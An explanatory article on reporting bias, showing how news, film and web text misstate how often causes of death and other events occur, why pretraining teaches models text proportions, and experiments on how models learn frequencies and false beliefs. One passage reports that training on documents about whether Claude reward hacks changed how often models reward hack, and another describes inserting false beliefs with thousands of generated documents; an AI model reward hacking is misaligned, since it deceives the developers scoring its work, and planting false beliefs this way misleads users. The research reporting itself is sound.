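# Gaps between how often things are written about and how often they happen in language model beliefs

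## How does what gets written about differ from what happens?

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, its developer has it repeatedly predict the next word in an enormous body of writing, and adjusts it each time to give the actual next word a higher probability. Instruction tuning then trains the model further to follow requests and behave as its developer wants. Most of the information a model can provide about the world comes from pretraining, and so from what people bothered to write down.

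People do not write about things in proportion to how often those things happen, so a language model's beliefs could reflect either how often things happen or how often people write about them. Here, a "belief" means only the frequency or probability that a model states or acts on when asked in a given way, and implies nothing about inner experience. Causes of death are unusually useful for measuring the gap between writing and events, because governments count the deaths and the articles about them are kept in archives.

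Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Fox News website. Heart disease and cancer caused 56% of these deaths but got 7% of the coverage. Homicide and terrorism got more than half of the coverage, although terrorism killed only 16 people in the country that year. The three outlets covered nearly the same subjects despite their quite different politics. In a methodology note with the same title, Acisu (2025) repeated the count on more than 200 American news sources. Cancer and COVID-19 got a somewhat larger share of the coverage there, but the overall shares were still much closer to those of the three outlets than to the shares of deaths.

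### From deaths to mentions

World frequency is how often something exists or happens in a stated population and period. In the comparison above, heart disease accounted for 29% of deaths. A base rate is the world frequency of an outcome in a reference group, before anything is known about the particular case, such as the share of 60-year-old Americans who die of heart disease within a year. Text frequency is how often a body of text mentions something, and the reporting rate is the average number of mentions per occurrence. Reporting bias is the mismatch between text frequency and world frequency that arises when reporting rates differ from one thing to another.

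Write w for the world frequency of each thing in a set and r for its reporting rate. Then:

text share of i = wᵢrᵢ / Σⱼ wⱼrⱼ

The numerator is the number of mentions of thing i, and the denominator is the total number of mentions of everything in the set. If all the reporting rates were equal, they would cancel, and each thing's share of mentions would match its share of occurrences. Only relative rates matter, so a newspaper that doubled its coverage of every cause of death would leave each cause's share of mentions unchanged.

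Dividing something's share of the text by its share of real occurrences gives its reporting rate relative to the average for the whole set. Heart disease caused 29% of the deaths and got 2.8% of the New York Times coverage, a ratio of about 0.097. For homicide, the ratio was 43. Dividing 43 by 0.097 shows that a homicide death got, on average, roughly 445 times as much coverage as a death from heart disease.

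That figure is rough because the count included every article that used a cause's keywords more than once, whether or not the article reported a death. Acisu's keywords for homicide include assault, shooting and domestic violence, so the 445 measures coverage of a topic per death, including coverage of a lot of violence that killed nobody. The terrorism figure (over 18,000 times its share of deaths) is even rougher, because the coverage includes articles about terrorism in conflicts, while the deaths include only those inside the United States.

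Isch's *Death in the news* directly computed articles per death for 14 risks in major US publications from 1999 to 2020. Heart disease got one article for every 323 deaths, homicide one for every three, and terrorism 36 for each death. Homicide therefore got about 100 times as many articles per death as heart disease, a quarter of the other estimate. The two estimates use different years, outlets and search terms, so close agreement would be surprising.

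In principle, we can reverse the formula and recover the world frequencies by dividing each text share by its reporting rate, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. But to work out the reporting rates, we need a count of the deaths from another source as well as the mention counts.

These rates also change over time. Isch found that changes in the number of deaths accounted for only about 2% of the changes in coverage, so a rise in mentions is poor evidence that something has become more common. Unrelated events affect coverage too. Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. American relief depended on whether a disaster coincided with other big news, such as the Olympic Games, and they argue that the only plausible reason is that the other news reduced coverage of the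 disaster.

### Why some things get more words than others

News outlets favour events that are new. Our World in Data points out that nearly 2,000 Americans die of heart disease every day, so a headline about those deaths would be the same tomorrow as today. A murder story has a named victim and a narrative, and readers click on it. Editors and readers respond to each other, which keeps rare events prominent in the news.

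News coverage of a disaster depends heavily on its type, not only on how many people it kills. Our World in Data's *How many deaths make a natural disaster newsworthy?* (2017) reports an estimate by Eisensee and Strömberg that a food shortage has to kill nearly 40,000 people to have the same chance of US television coverage as a volcano that kills one. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles from news sources in 123 countries and found that coverage of disasters abroad heavily favored earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

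Newspapers also cover distant events less often. In *Large scale analysis of violent death count in daily newspapers*, Casolino (2020) used the archives of the New York Times and three Italian papers to estimate that they report only about half of the foreign events that kill between two and ten people. Casolino extrapolated this figure from how coverage declines among larger events, assuming that small ones would follow the same curve if editors treated them alike.

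The gap also appears outside journalism. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, named it "reporting bias" as a problem for machines that learn from text, and much of their explanation applies to ordinary talk. They start from the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, under which speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more. Listeners already know that people have two legs and that pencils are often yellow, so speakers mention the man with one leg and the blue pencil. Gordon and Van Durme add that people talk about what they care about, even when it is unsurprising, and leave out unusual but trivial facts, such as a scratch on someone's arm.

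Part of the evidence comes from a collection of about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. "Murdered" appears in it 2.8 million times and "breathed" 725,000 times. It mentions people being late 369,000 times and being on time 24,000 times. From a different set of texts, a program called Knext extracted almost a million instances of the general claim that a person may have eyes and fewer than 1,600 instances of the claim that a person may have a spleen.

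The travel figures are the most useful because they allow us to calculate a reporting rate. In 2006 the United States had 4.3 million car crashes and 83 airplane crashes, while the web text had 1.75 million mentions of car crashes or accidents and 604,000 mentions of plane crashes or accidents. That is 0.4 mentions per car crash and about 7,300 per plane crash, a ratio of about 18,000 to 1. Neither rate means much alone, because the mentions come from many years and countries while the crashes come from one year in one country, but that mismatch could not plausibly produce a gap this large.

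Text frequency is still of some use as a guide. In the same collection, brown hair gets more mentions than red (595,000 to 383,000). The order is right, but the counts make red hair look far more common than it is. Text can also convey ordinary facts indirectly, which a learner that only counted assertions would miss. As Gordon and Van Durme note, someone who writes "Both my legs hurt" assumes that people have two legs, and someone who reports that a dropped glass didn't break implies that dropped glasses usually break.

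Films show some causes of death much more or less often than they occur. *Hollywood's misrepresentation of death* (Beauregard, Danforth and Dodds, 2024) compares the causes of 59,909 film deaths, taken from a fan-written wiki, with the causes of American deaths in 2021. Heart disease caused 1% of the film deaths and 19.6% of the real ones. Alzheimer's disease killed ten characters. The paper found no film deaths from diabetes, which caused 2.9% of real deaths. Suicide caused 3.9% of film deaths and 1.4% of real ones. Beauregard and colleagues describe accidents as over-represented in film, but by their own percentages accidents are under-represented, at 2.1% of film deaths and 6.4% of real ones.

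The bigger limitation is that 92.4% of the film deaths are in an undivided "other" category. This presumably includes murders, as well as any heart attacks that the wiki described in words the search didn't look for. So the study is adequate evidence that films underrepresent the common diseases, but it shows little about which causes of death appear instead.

The reporting rate for a death from heart disease therefore differs between newspapers, medical journals and thrillers, and pretraining text mixes such sources.

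### Two errors in people's estimates

Psychologists were asking whether skewed coverage produces skewed beliefs long before language models existed. The standard reference is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In one of its experiments, 39 people learned that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year and then estimated the yearly deaths from 40 other causes. A second group started from a different figure, 1,000 deaths from electrocution, and gave broadly similar results. The researchers plotted the average estimates against the recorded numbers and fitted a curve, which gives the expected estimate for any recorded number of deaths.

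| Cause | Recorded deaths a year | Average estimate | Estimate expected from the curve | Estimate relative to the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 190 | 1.97 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | 380 | 1.82 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 | 400 | 0.32 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | 4,000 | 2.10 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 6,300 | 0.34 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 | 53,000 | 0.49 |

The curve itself is too flat. It lies above the true death counts for causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and below them for more common ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues call this the primary bias. It is a case of shrinkage, the pull of uncertain estimates toward a middle value. People who are unsure will guess too high for rare things and too low for common ones even if every death gets the same coverage. One explanation the researchers offer is that people start from some representative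 number and don't move far enough from it. Consistent with that, the group given the 50,000 figure gave higher estimates than the other group for 34 of the 41 causes.

They call the distance of a particular cause of death from the curve the secondary bias. Tornadoes and lightning killed about the same number of people, yet the average estimate of tornado deaths was more than five times as high. Over 184 days in 1975, the local newspaper reported 36 deaths from tornadoes and one from lightning. It also reported homicides 9.6 times as often as suicides, though suicides were more common.

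Only the secondary bias points to textual salience, meaning how prominent something is in text relative to how often it happens. Confusing the two biases can therefore make the effect of salience look too small or too large. Participants estimated homicide deaths at less than half the true number, but that was still twice their estimate for a typical cause of death of that frequency, so the underestimate doesn't show that crime reporting had no effect on them. They overestimated botulism deaths about 190-fold, and sensational headlines can't explain all of that error because shrinkage alone accounts for a factor of nearly 100.

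If a person or a model overestimates rare dangers and underestimates common ones, that alone doesn't show that coverage is the cause. *Perceptions of control over different causes of death*, a preregistered study in the United Kingdom, found that people underestimated cancer and cardiovascular disease and overestimated injuries, infections, and drugs and alcohol. It suggests media reporting as a possible explanation. But the common causes in its list are also the ones that get too little news coverage, so shrinkage and salience predict the same result. A test that separates them needs pairs like tornado and lightning, which have the same true frequency but different amounts of coverage.

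Recent evidence also casts doubt on the secondary bias. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the 1978 data along with two later datasets, from Germany and Switzerland, that had both people's estimates and a measure of media coverage. The media exaggerated dramatic causes of death in all three. People's estimates did so only in the 1978 data, and with all three combined the evidence favored no difference between dramatic and undramatic causes. Across the datasets, the number of deaths from each cause that participants could recall in their own social circles predicted their estimates. Pachur used rank orders, which can hide errors of size, so this doesn't show that people's numbers are right, but it does undercut the popular view that people simply absorb their estimates from the news.

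It also makes the human result an unreliable guide to language models. The participants could apparently discount what they had read and judge from the people they knew. A language model has no acquaintances, so any correction to its picture of how people die has to come from other text, including mortality tables, or from later training.

### Not knowing a base rate and ignoring one

Another error looks like an effect of coverage but has a different cause. Participants in 1978 gave a higher estimate for deaths from smallpox (88) than for deaths from smallpox vaccination (38), when the recorded numbers were zero and eight. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that people were instead judging how likely someone with smallpox is to die of it. That judgment neglects the base rate, because although smallpox is far deadlier than the vaccine, nobody was catching it and a great many people were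 getting vaccinated.

Ignoring a base rate is different from having the wrong one, as a made-up medical test shows. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and the test catches every case but also flags 5% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive and one of them will be ill, so a positive result means roughly a 2% chance of disease. Someone who has these figures and answers 95% has ignored the base rate. Someone else who has never seen the prevalence might think one person in 20 has the disease because it is often in the news. That person would answer about 51% even with flawless reasoning.

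Both answers are badly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the stated things turn out to be true. Only the 51% answer is the kind of mistake that reporting bias can cause. Supplying the true prevalence would fix it, but wouldn't fix the 95% answer, because the person who gave that answer already had the prevalence.

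## Why would a model trained on text learn the text's frequencies?

The person who thought that one in 20 people had the disease reasoned well from a wrong base rate. There is a simple reason to expect language models to make the same kind of mistake. Pretraining rewards a model for reproducing the proportions in its training text, and many of those proportions differ greatly from the ones in the world.

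The mathematics behind this argument is sound, but its implications for a model's beliefs are less clear. This is because the training text includes mortality tables as well as thrillers, and a good enough model can sometimes infer what writers left unsaid.

### What pretraining rewards

For each word in the training text (strictly, each token, which may be a piece of a word), the model's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that word. Training reduces the average penalty over the whole text, which is called the cross-entropy.

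Write p(c) for how often a context c occurs in the text, p(x|c) for the share of those occurrences in which the word x comes next, and q(x|c) for the model's probability. The cross-entropy is

L = −Σ_c p(c) Σ_x p(x|c) log q(x|c)

which splits into two parts:

L = H + Σ_c p(c) D(p(·|c) ‖ q(·|c))

H is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor, and training can't change it. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the text's proportions. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So the cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches the text's proportions in every context.

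Every quantity in these formulas describes the text or the model, and none counts deaths or crashes. Krestnikov (2026) points out in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* that minimising cross-entropy also minimises the length of the code that could store the text, and adds that "models compress text, not reality".

In Gordon and Van Durme's web text from the previous section, 74% of the mentions of car and plane crashes were about cars and 26% were about planes. The United States had about 52,000 car crashes for every plane crash. If a certain context were always followed by a mention of one or the other, in the same 74 to 26 proportion, a model that predicted 74% and 26% would get an average penalty of 0.57 (using natural logarithms). A model that predicted the recorded crash proportions would get 2.79, because it would get a huge penalty whenever the text mentioned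 a plane crash. Further training would move the second model away from the real proportions.

This result describes the best possible score, which real models don't reach. Most long passages occur only once in the training text, so there is no useful proportion to match and the model has to generalise from similar passages. The mathematics doesn't determine which passages count as similar. Instruction tuning then trains the model towards a different goal, which could move its answers closer to real-world frequencies or further from them.

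### Different prompts have different frequencies

A model predicts text best by matching it separately in each context, so there is no single text frequency of heart disease for it to learn. "He died of" appears in novels, obituaries and news stories, while "The share of deaths due to heart disease is" appears in health statistics, followed by a number. A model that matched the text perfectly could give heart disease a low probability after the first phrase and still complete the second with the correct figure.

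The cross-entropy argument therefore predicts that a model will state a number that people write, which will be accurate where writers copy official figures and inaccurate where they repeat a myth. It also implies that the way a researcher elicits a belief from a model can change which belief the model expresses.

The way models interpret "may" and "must" is a small example of this. "May" usually expresses possibility ("it may rain") and less often permission, while "must" usually expresses obligation and less often a conclusion ("you must be tired"). In general English, the usual sense accounts for 83% of uses of "may" and 84% of uses of "must". *Modal Sense Disambiguation in Language Models* (2026) reports that Pythia, a family of openly available models, scored 99% and 98% on the usual senses but only 27% and 19% on the rarer ones. Across the models trained on general text, the tilt toward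 the usual sense was clearest on sentences that are hard to interpret, and models used helpful context when a sentence had some. The usual sense therefore works like a default. Frequency isn't a complete explanation, though, because models trained on speech to children didn't consistently show the opposite preferences that the statistics of such speech would predict.

### What a perfect reader could recover

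Writers follow regular patterns in leaving out what everyone knows, and a learner could in principle exploit those patterns. In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved a theorem based on a version of this idea. They asked whether a model that predicts text perfectly must have information about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true.

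Their theory assumes many speakers, each with a complete set of beliefs about the world. The model is trained on all the speakers' pooled texts, without direct access to their beliefs.

Suppose speakers are very simple and choose at random among the sentences they believe. Let x be "John has at least two cats" and y be "John has at least one cat". Anyone who believes x also believes y, so after saying x, a speaker is exactly as likely to say y next as to repeat x. After saying y, a speaker is less likely to say x than to repeat y, because some people who say y believe that John has exactly one cat and would never say x. So x entails y exactly when the text "x y" is as probable as the text "x x", and a perfect model assigns both texts their true probabilities.

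People don't talk like that, of course. The main theorem is about speakers who follow Grice's principles, weighing how much a sentence tells the listener against the cost of saying it. For these speakers, with $ marking the end of a text, x entails y if and only if

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The right-hand side is how likely speakers are to repeat y right after saying it, relative to stopping. A listener learns nothing from the repetition, so this ratio gives the rate at which speakers say y when it is completely redundant. The left-hand side is the same ratio when they have just said x instead. If the two are equal, y is as redundant after x as it is after itself.

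A learner with a good model of speakers' habits could estimate frequencies partly from what speakers leave out, treating the absence of a statement as a sign that the fact is obvious.

But the theorem needs strong assumptions. The model has to predict the text perfectly, speakers have to say only what they believe, and listeners have to absorb everything they have already heard. Merrill and colleagues also estimate that, using raw counts, the test would need about 10¹⁰ sentences of text to handle four-word sentences. That is roughly the training text of GPT-3, a large model from 2020. For ten-word sentences it would need about 10¹⁷, or ten million times as much.

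Even granting all this, the theorem recovers logical relations between sentences, not how often things happen. The paper distinguishes how often a sentence appears in the corpus from how likely it is to be true, and the theorem gives no way to infer one from the other. The pooled text also gives more weight to the beliefs of people who write more. A perfect reader would learn what writers believe, and writers can also be wrong about tornadoes. The theorem shows that text statistics can contain more than a count of assertions, but it doesn't show that a learner can undo reporting bias.

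Two years later, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2, using ordinary English sentence pairs that people had labelled for entailment. The test did better than chance, and generally did better with models that predicted text better. But on the broad collections of sentence pairs, the pattern was the reverse of what the theory predicts. According to the theory, speakers avoid sentences that their earlier sentences already entail, but the models gave entailed continuations higher scores than other continuations. Only some constructions, such as sentences joined by "and" or "or", fit the theory.

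The likely reason is that people repeat themselves, often to explain what they have said. The researchers took runs of six sentences from books, news, Wikipedia and other sources and counted how often the first five entailed the sixth. The share ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one news collection. They calculated that speakers who avoid redundancy would produce such a sentence less than once in 20,000.

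This is a serious warning for any attempt to correct for what writers leave out, because a correction based on the textbook theory of cooperative speech would have gone in the wrong direction here. A neural network doesn't start from that theory and could learn writers' actual habits from the text. The test shows that models are sensitive to relations of meaning, but not that they use this sensitivity to correct the frequencies they learn.

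Writers may also omit some information so often that too little remains for a model to learn from. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) reports that people who write image captions tend to leave out where and when things are unless asked, and suggests that larger models won't solve the problem.

### Removing documents and adding contradictions

The best way to find out whether models follow the text's frequencies is to change the text and train again.

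Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested how deleting documents from a large collection of web text affected the accuracy of a model with 4.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They grouped trivia questions into bands by the number of documents that mentioned both the subject of the question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. They took 100 questions from each band, deleted all the documents matching those questions, about 30% of the collection, and trained a new model on the rest. Accuracy dropped a lot on questions that originally had many documents. It dropped little on questions that originally had few, since the original model already did badly on those.

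The deletions are much better evidence than the correlation between document counts and accuracy, which could arise if questions about rare facts were harder. The experiment varied repetition and tested whether the model could recall a fact, not how common the model takes something to be. There is a theoretical reason to expect recall to depend on repetition. Facts like birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer them from other facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives a minimum error rate for such facts from the share of them that appear exactly once in training.

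Krestnikov tested what happens when documents disagree, which removing documents can't show. He trained small models from scratch on 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. In one version of the text, the errors were random. In another, a single false rule produced all the errors for a given type of problem. The main measure was the probability the model gave to the correct answer, as a share of the total it gave to the correct answer and all the possible errors. A model that copied the frequencies in the text would score 50%.

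With random errors, a model of 86 million parameters scored 59%. With the consistent false rule, it scored 48.8%, or 49.3% on problems where both answers were equally long. So training gave the truth a modest advantage over errors the model couldn't predict, but none over a consistent falsehood. When the consistent falsehood was also more common than the truth, it got the higher probability in most comparisons: 72% when it made up 60% of the text, and 90% when it made up 80%.

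The same held for real prose. Krestnikov rewrote half of a collection of Wikipedia paragraphs with consistent substitutions, changing every "France" to "Japan" and so on. The models preferred the original paragraph slightly less than half the time.

An earlier version of this work reported a much larger preference for truth, but Krestnikov withdrew that result because the comparison behind it was flawed. Suppose half of the solutions are correct and the other half are split equally among ten different errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives 50% to the correct answer and 5% to each error, so the correct answer is more probable than any single error even though the model has no preference for truth. On this flawed comparison, the 86-million-parameter model appears to favour the truth 87% of the time.

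Outside the laboratory, a model can therefore give true answers just by copying, wherever people who are right agree and people who are wrong disagree with each other. Copying doesn't avoid reporting bias in this way. The New York Times and Fox News neglect heart disease to nearly the same extent, so the skew is much more like the consistent false rule than like random errors.

These models were small, up to about three billion parameters, and almost all of the evidence is about mathematics. Consistent errors often survive training, but apparently not always. One consistent rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in each problem, left the correct answer with 55.6% at the 86-million-parameter size, and Krestnikov has no explanation for it.

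### Showing against telling

A text can convey a frequency by containing many examples in the relevant proportion or by stating the proportion. *Tell, don't show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023) tested these two methods against each other. Its models are far weaker than current ones, but the experiment is unusually relevant here because it taught the models a frequency.

Researchers wrote 300 short profiles of teachers from various countries. In one version, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women. Other versions reversed this. Models trained on the profiles roughly reproduced the proportions, even for countries on the same continents that had no profiles. The researchers then added plain statements about some of these missing countries, for example that most teachers in Italy were women. These statements contradicted the continental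 pattern but not any individual profile.

The models then completed a profile that began "Teacher from Italy:". A model that followed the examples would describe a woman about 20% of the time, and one that followed the statement would do so around 90% of the time. The results give the shift toward the statement in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a woman to that of a man.

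| What the statements and the test looked like | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters | Llama-2, 7 billion | Llama-2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and test both name the country | 0.52 | 1.46 | 0.99 |
| Statement avoids the words "male" and "female" | 0.35 | 1.06 | 0.37 |
| Test names the country's capital instead | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Statement names only large cities | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

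A shift of 0.52 would move a 20% probability to about 30%, and a shift of 1.46 would move it to about 52%. So the statements had an effect, but less than the examples did. Within the GPT-3 family, the effect grew only a little with model size, from 0.31 at 0.4 billion parameters to 0.52 in a model more than 400 times larger. Adding statements that correctly described countries in the examples usually strengthened the effect (to 0.64 in the largest GPT-3 model), perhaps because the model then had evidence that such statements predict other text.

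The last three rows matter because simple word association could explain the result in the first. If "Italy" often appears near "female", then "female" becomes more likely after "Italy", whatever the sentence says. The effects shrank in these variations but mostly remained, so the models had learned some of what the statements meant.

In a second experiment, the examples showed a chatbot refusing all medical questions, while separate statements said that it should answer questions about particular body parts. The statements shifted the log-odds of answering by 0.58. That would raise a 1% chance to a little under 2%. (Meinke and Evans say 3%, which doesn't match their own measurement.)

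Stating the proportion did badly here partly because the test used the same format as the examples, with prompts like "He died of". Asking what share of Italian teachers are women would presumably have favoured the statements. The experiment suggests that a model can be trained on text that states one proportion and still produce examples in a different one, but it doesn't show that models ignore statistics in general.

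Later work also found effects from describing a quite different behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how developers score its work. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discussed whether Anthropic's model Claude tends to reward hack, but contained no examples of it. Training on these documents could make reward hacking more or less common.

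### Inserting a claim thousands of times

To measure how repetition changes a model's belief in a claim, researchers need to know how often the claim already appeared in its training data. *The Future of Facts* (2026) argues that this is hard to estimate for real facts, even with full access to the training data, so it uses invented ones, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease. In another approach, called synthetic document finetuning, researchers pick a false claim, generate thousands of documents that assume it is true, and continue training the model on them.

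In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-tuned model, on generated documents that presented false claims as true. For each of 24 claims, they generated 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and mixed them with an equal number of ordinary web pages. One claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F). Others ranged from conceivable news stories to the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance.

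The models adopted most of the beliefs. They used the claims when they wrote code or made rough estimates of related quantities. When the researchers told a model that it had just learned something false and should rely on common sense, its agreement with the claim fell only slightly. The models also kept the plausible beliefs after debating a second model that pointed out contradictions. When the researchers instead put the claims in a persuasive prompt, without further training, the claims affected the models' work on related tasks, but the models often abandoned them when challenged in this way.

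Inserted claims were less robust when they contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet labelled it false when asked to criticise a text containing it. In a smaller model, a classifier using internal activations could distinguish most inserted falsehoods from true statements, but not the most plausible ones.

Slocum and colleagues then varied the ingredients:

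- **Repetition.** Belief usually appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, and the most absurd claims benefited from still more. For plausible claims, repeating a smaller set of documents worked about as well as using new ones. For one absurd claim, cutting the set from 40,000 to 2,000 while keeping the amount of training the same reduced belief from 80% to 50%.
- **Consistency.** Starting from poor documents, the researchers got large gains by removing contradictions and by asserting the claim more directly. Making the documents more realistic mattered much less. Naming famous people and institutions, unknown ones or none at all made no difference.
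- **Diversity.** A wider variety of documents had little effect on direct questions, but it greatly increased the models' use of the claim in related reasoning.
- **Prior plausibility.** The probability that the model gave to the false answer before the extra training accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in success between claims, on most of the measures.

Repetition was necessary, and how much a claim needed depended on how plausible it already was to the model. But these two causes aren't entirely separate, because how plausible a claim is to a model depends largely on the model's earlier training text. Part of the "prior" is therefore repetition from before the experiment.

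Famous names had no effect, which is evidence against the idea that models learn base rates mainly from authoritative sources. But the documents in the experiment all agreed with each other, so it didn't test what happens when a statistical office reports one rate and a thousand news stories imply another.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) compares stating a false claim once in a model's prompt with training models on 10,000 documents about it. The original model almost never used the claim in its prompt as its own knowledge, and when it went along with the claim, it nearly always said where the claim came from. The trained models used the claim without naming a source, and were better at defending it when a user said that authoritative sources disagreed.

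The researchers also tried to get the same effect without separate training for each claim. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, always with the claim itself in the prompt, then asked it simple questions about claims it had never seen. The share of answers that treated the prompt's claim as the model's own knowledge rose from 9% without this training to 65% after 100 training claims and 86% after 10,000. These beliefs still held up less well under push-back than those from 10,000 documents on a single claim. They were also weaker for events after the model's original training text ends, because the model tended to attribute them to the prompt. The model had no earlier belief about these events to overcome, so the absence of a conflicting belief evidently isn't enough for a model to treat a claim as its own knowledge.

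Training a model on a claim can affect it well beyond the claim's subject. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false claim got worse at telling real things from invented ones. *what happens when you train models on false facts* reports that in a three-billion-parameter model, a false belief changed related beliefs but also unrelated ones that should have stayed the same. An eight-billion-parameter model kept the unrelated beliefs more stable but didn't always update the related ones.

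These experiments are a poor guide to how much exposure a claim needs in pretraining. Slocum and colleagues used forty thousand documents, which is within the normal range for a trivia fact, since Kandpal and colleagues found that such facts often have between a hundred and a hundred thousand. But the model saw those documents at the end of training, when they made up half of its data.

### How often something is mentioned, and what is said about it

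A model can learn from mention frequency that people write about terrorism a lot, and from the text's content that terrorism killed 16 people in the United States in 2023. Mention frequency and content can support opposite conclusions about how often something happens.

Suppose someone adds 10,000 articles to a model's training text, each explaining how rare terrorism is and giving that figure of 16 deaths. A model that estimated how often something happens from how often it is mentioned would now overestimate terrorism even more, while a model that learned from the content would have a more accurate estimate. By the cross-entropy argument, one model could do both. It could become more likely to continue "He was killed by a" with "terrorist" while correctly answering a direct question about the number of deaths.

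There is some evidence that content has effects of its own. Kandpal and colleagues counted the documents that mentioned only the subject of a question, or only its answer. When the two rarely appeared together, neither count was related to accuracy. A model can evidently be trained on many documents about Dante without learning where he was born. Meinke and Evans's statements changed the models' predictions even without the words "male" and "female". *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports that reactions to events can be enough, so the content needn't be stated plainly.

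The effect of mentions alone is harder to determine. Slocum and colleagues, like Sutradhar and Roger, inserted documents that asserted a claim, so mentions and assertions increased together. A clean test would add thousands of stories that feature some danger but never say how common it is, then ask the model to continue a story and to estimate the number of deaths. The cross-entropy argument predicts that the stories would change. If the model's estimate of deaths also rose, the model would be treating mentions as evidence of how common the danger is.

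## How well do models know how common things are?

In most tests so far, models have known something about how common things are, often enough to put people or places in roughly the right order, but their numerical estimates have been poor. The results depend partly on the elicitation, which is the way researchers draw a belief out of a model, and two elicitations can give quite different figures for the same thing. These errors are harder to explain, because several other causes produce the same ones as skewed coverage.

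### Ways of asking

In *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025) explain two methods for finding a model's estimate of how common something is, with marijuana use among 16-year-olds as their example.

One way to measure a model's belief is to give it a question such as "Has a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" with the options "A. yes" and "B. no". The researcher looks up the probabilities that the model's next token is A or B and ignores all other tokens. If these probabilities are 0.01 and 0.03, the model's belief that the answer is yes is calculated as 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.03), or 25%.

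In the other, the question is "What is the probability that a person aged 16 years ever used marijuana?" The 22 options are 0%, 100% and the twenty five-point intervals in between. The researcher takes the model's most probable option and uses the midpoint of the interval. If the same model chose "0%-5%", its belief would be 2.5%, a tenth of the other figure. (Both figures are illustrations, not measurements.)

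The yes-or-no question and the percentage question are different tasks, so it would be a mistake to ask which figure is the model's real belief. The yes-or-no question is about one person, and someone who knew that exactly 25% of 16-year-olds had used marijuana would be right most often by always answering "no". A model that has learned to give correct answers may therefore put almost all its probability on "no", even if it would give an accurate percentage when asked for one.

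When a company doesn't reveal its model's token probabilities, researchers need to estimate them by repeated sampling, which means asking the same question many times and counting the answers. This works if the sampling settings leave the probabilities unchanged, but even 100 repetitions can leave the estimate uncertain by about ten percentage points either way. Researchers can also ask the model for a full prior distribution, meaning the probability it assigns to each possible value. An answer like "about 15%, and almost certainly between 8% and 25%" gives both its best guess and its uncertainty.

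### Ten American datasets

Plečko and colleagues took real-world frequencies from ten datasets about the United States, nearly all from government agencies. The datasets cover jobs and income, health, medical spending, drug use, household finances, political views, university degrees, occupations and arrests. The researchers built 169 tasks from them. In 75 tasks, the model gets one characteristic and has to give the distribution of something else, such as diabetes by age group. In the other 94, it gets two to five characteristics, and the outcome is always yes or no. The most detailed diabetes task specifies age, education, sex, race and income.

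The score is based on the distance between the model's distribution Q and the real one P:

D = Σₓ P(x) Σ_y |P(y|x) − Q(y|x)|

For each group x, this adds up the absolute errors over all the possible answers y, then weights the group by its share of the population. The score is

S = 100 × max(0, 1 − D(model) / D(ignorant))

where D(ignorant) is the distance for a guesser with no knowledge of frequencies. One such guesser gives every answer the same probability. For yes-or-no outcomes, Plečko and colleagues add another, who says 0% for everyone if the outcome affects at most half the population and 100% otherwise. They use whichever guesser comes closer to the truth. A model gets the full 100 if its error is no bigger than the survey's own sampling error.

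If 20% of people have some condition, the better of the two guessers is the one who answers 0%, which is off by 20 percentage points. A model that estimates 10% is off by half as much and scores 50. A model that estimates 40% is also off by 20 points, so it scores zero.

The best open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters, averaged 22 out of 100 on the tasks with one characteristic and 17 on the tasks with several when measured by answer probabilities. They averaged 41 and 33 when measured by stated likelihood. The researchers also used stated likelihood to test OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini on 63 of the harder tasks. Both did better than the open-weight models, but still not well.

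Models did best on arrests, census questions, degrees and occupations. For all of these except the census questions, government websites publish the exact tables that the benchmark used. This fits the argument in the previous section that models can learn a frequency from text that states it. Plečko and colleagues checked whether models had memorised the questions and found no sign of it, because models didn't score higher on the tasks where their answers were most certain. But a model can learn a table of arrests without seeing a benchmark question about it, so this check doesn't rule out that models learned the frequencies from the published tables.

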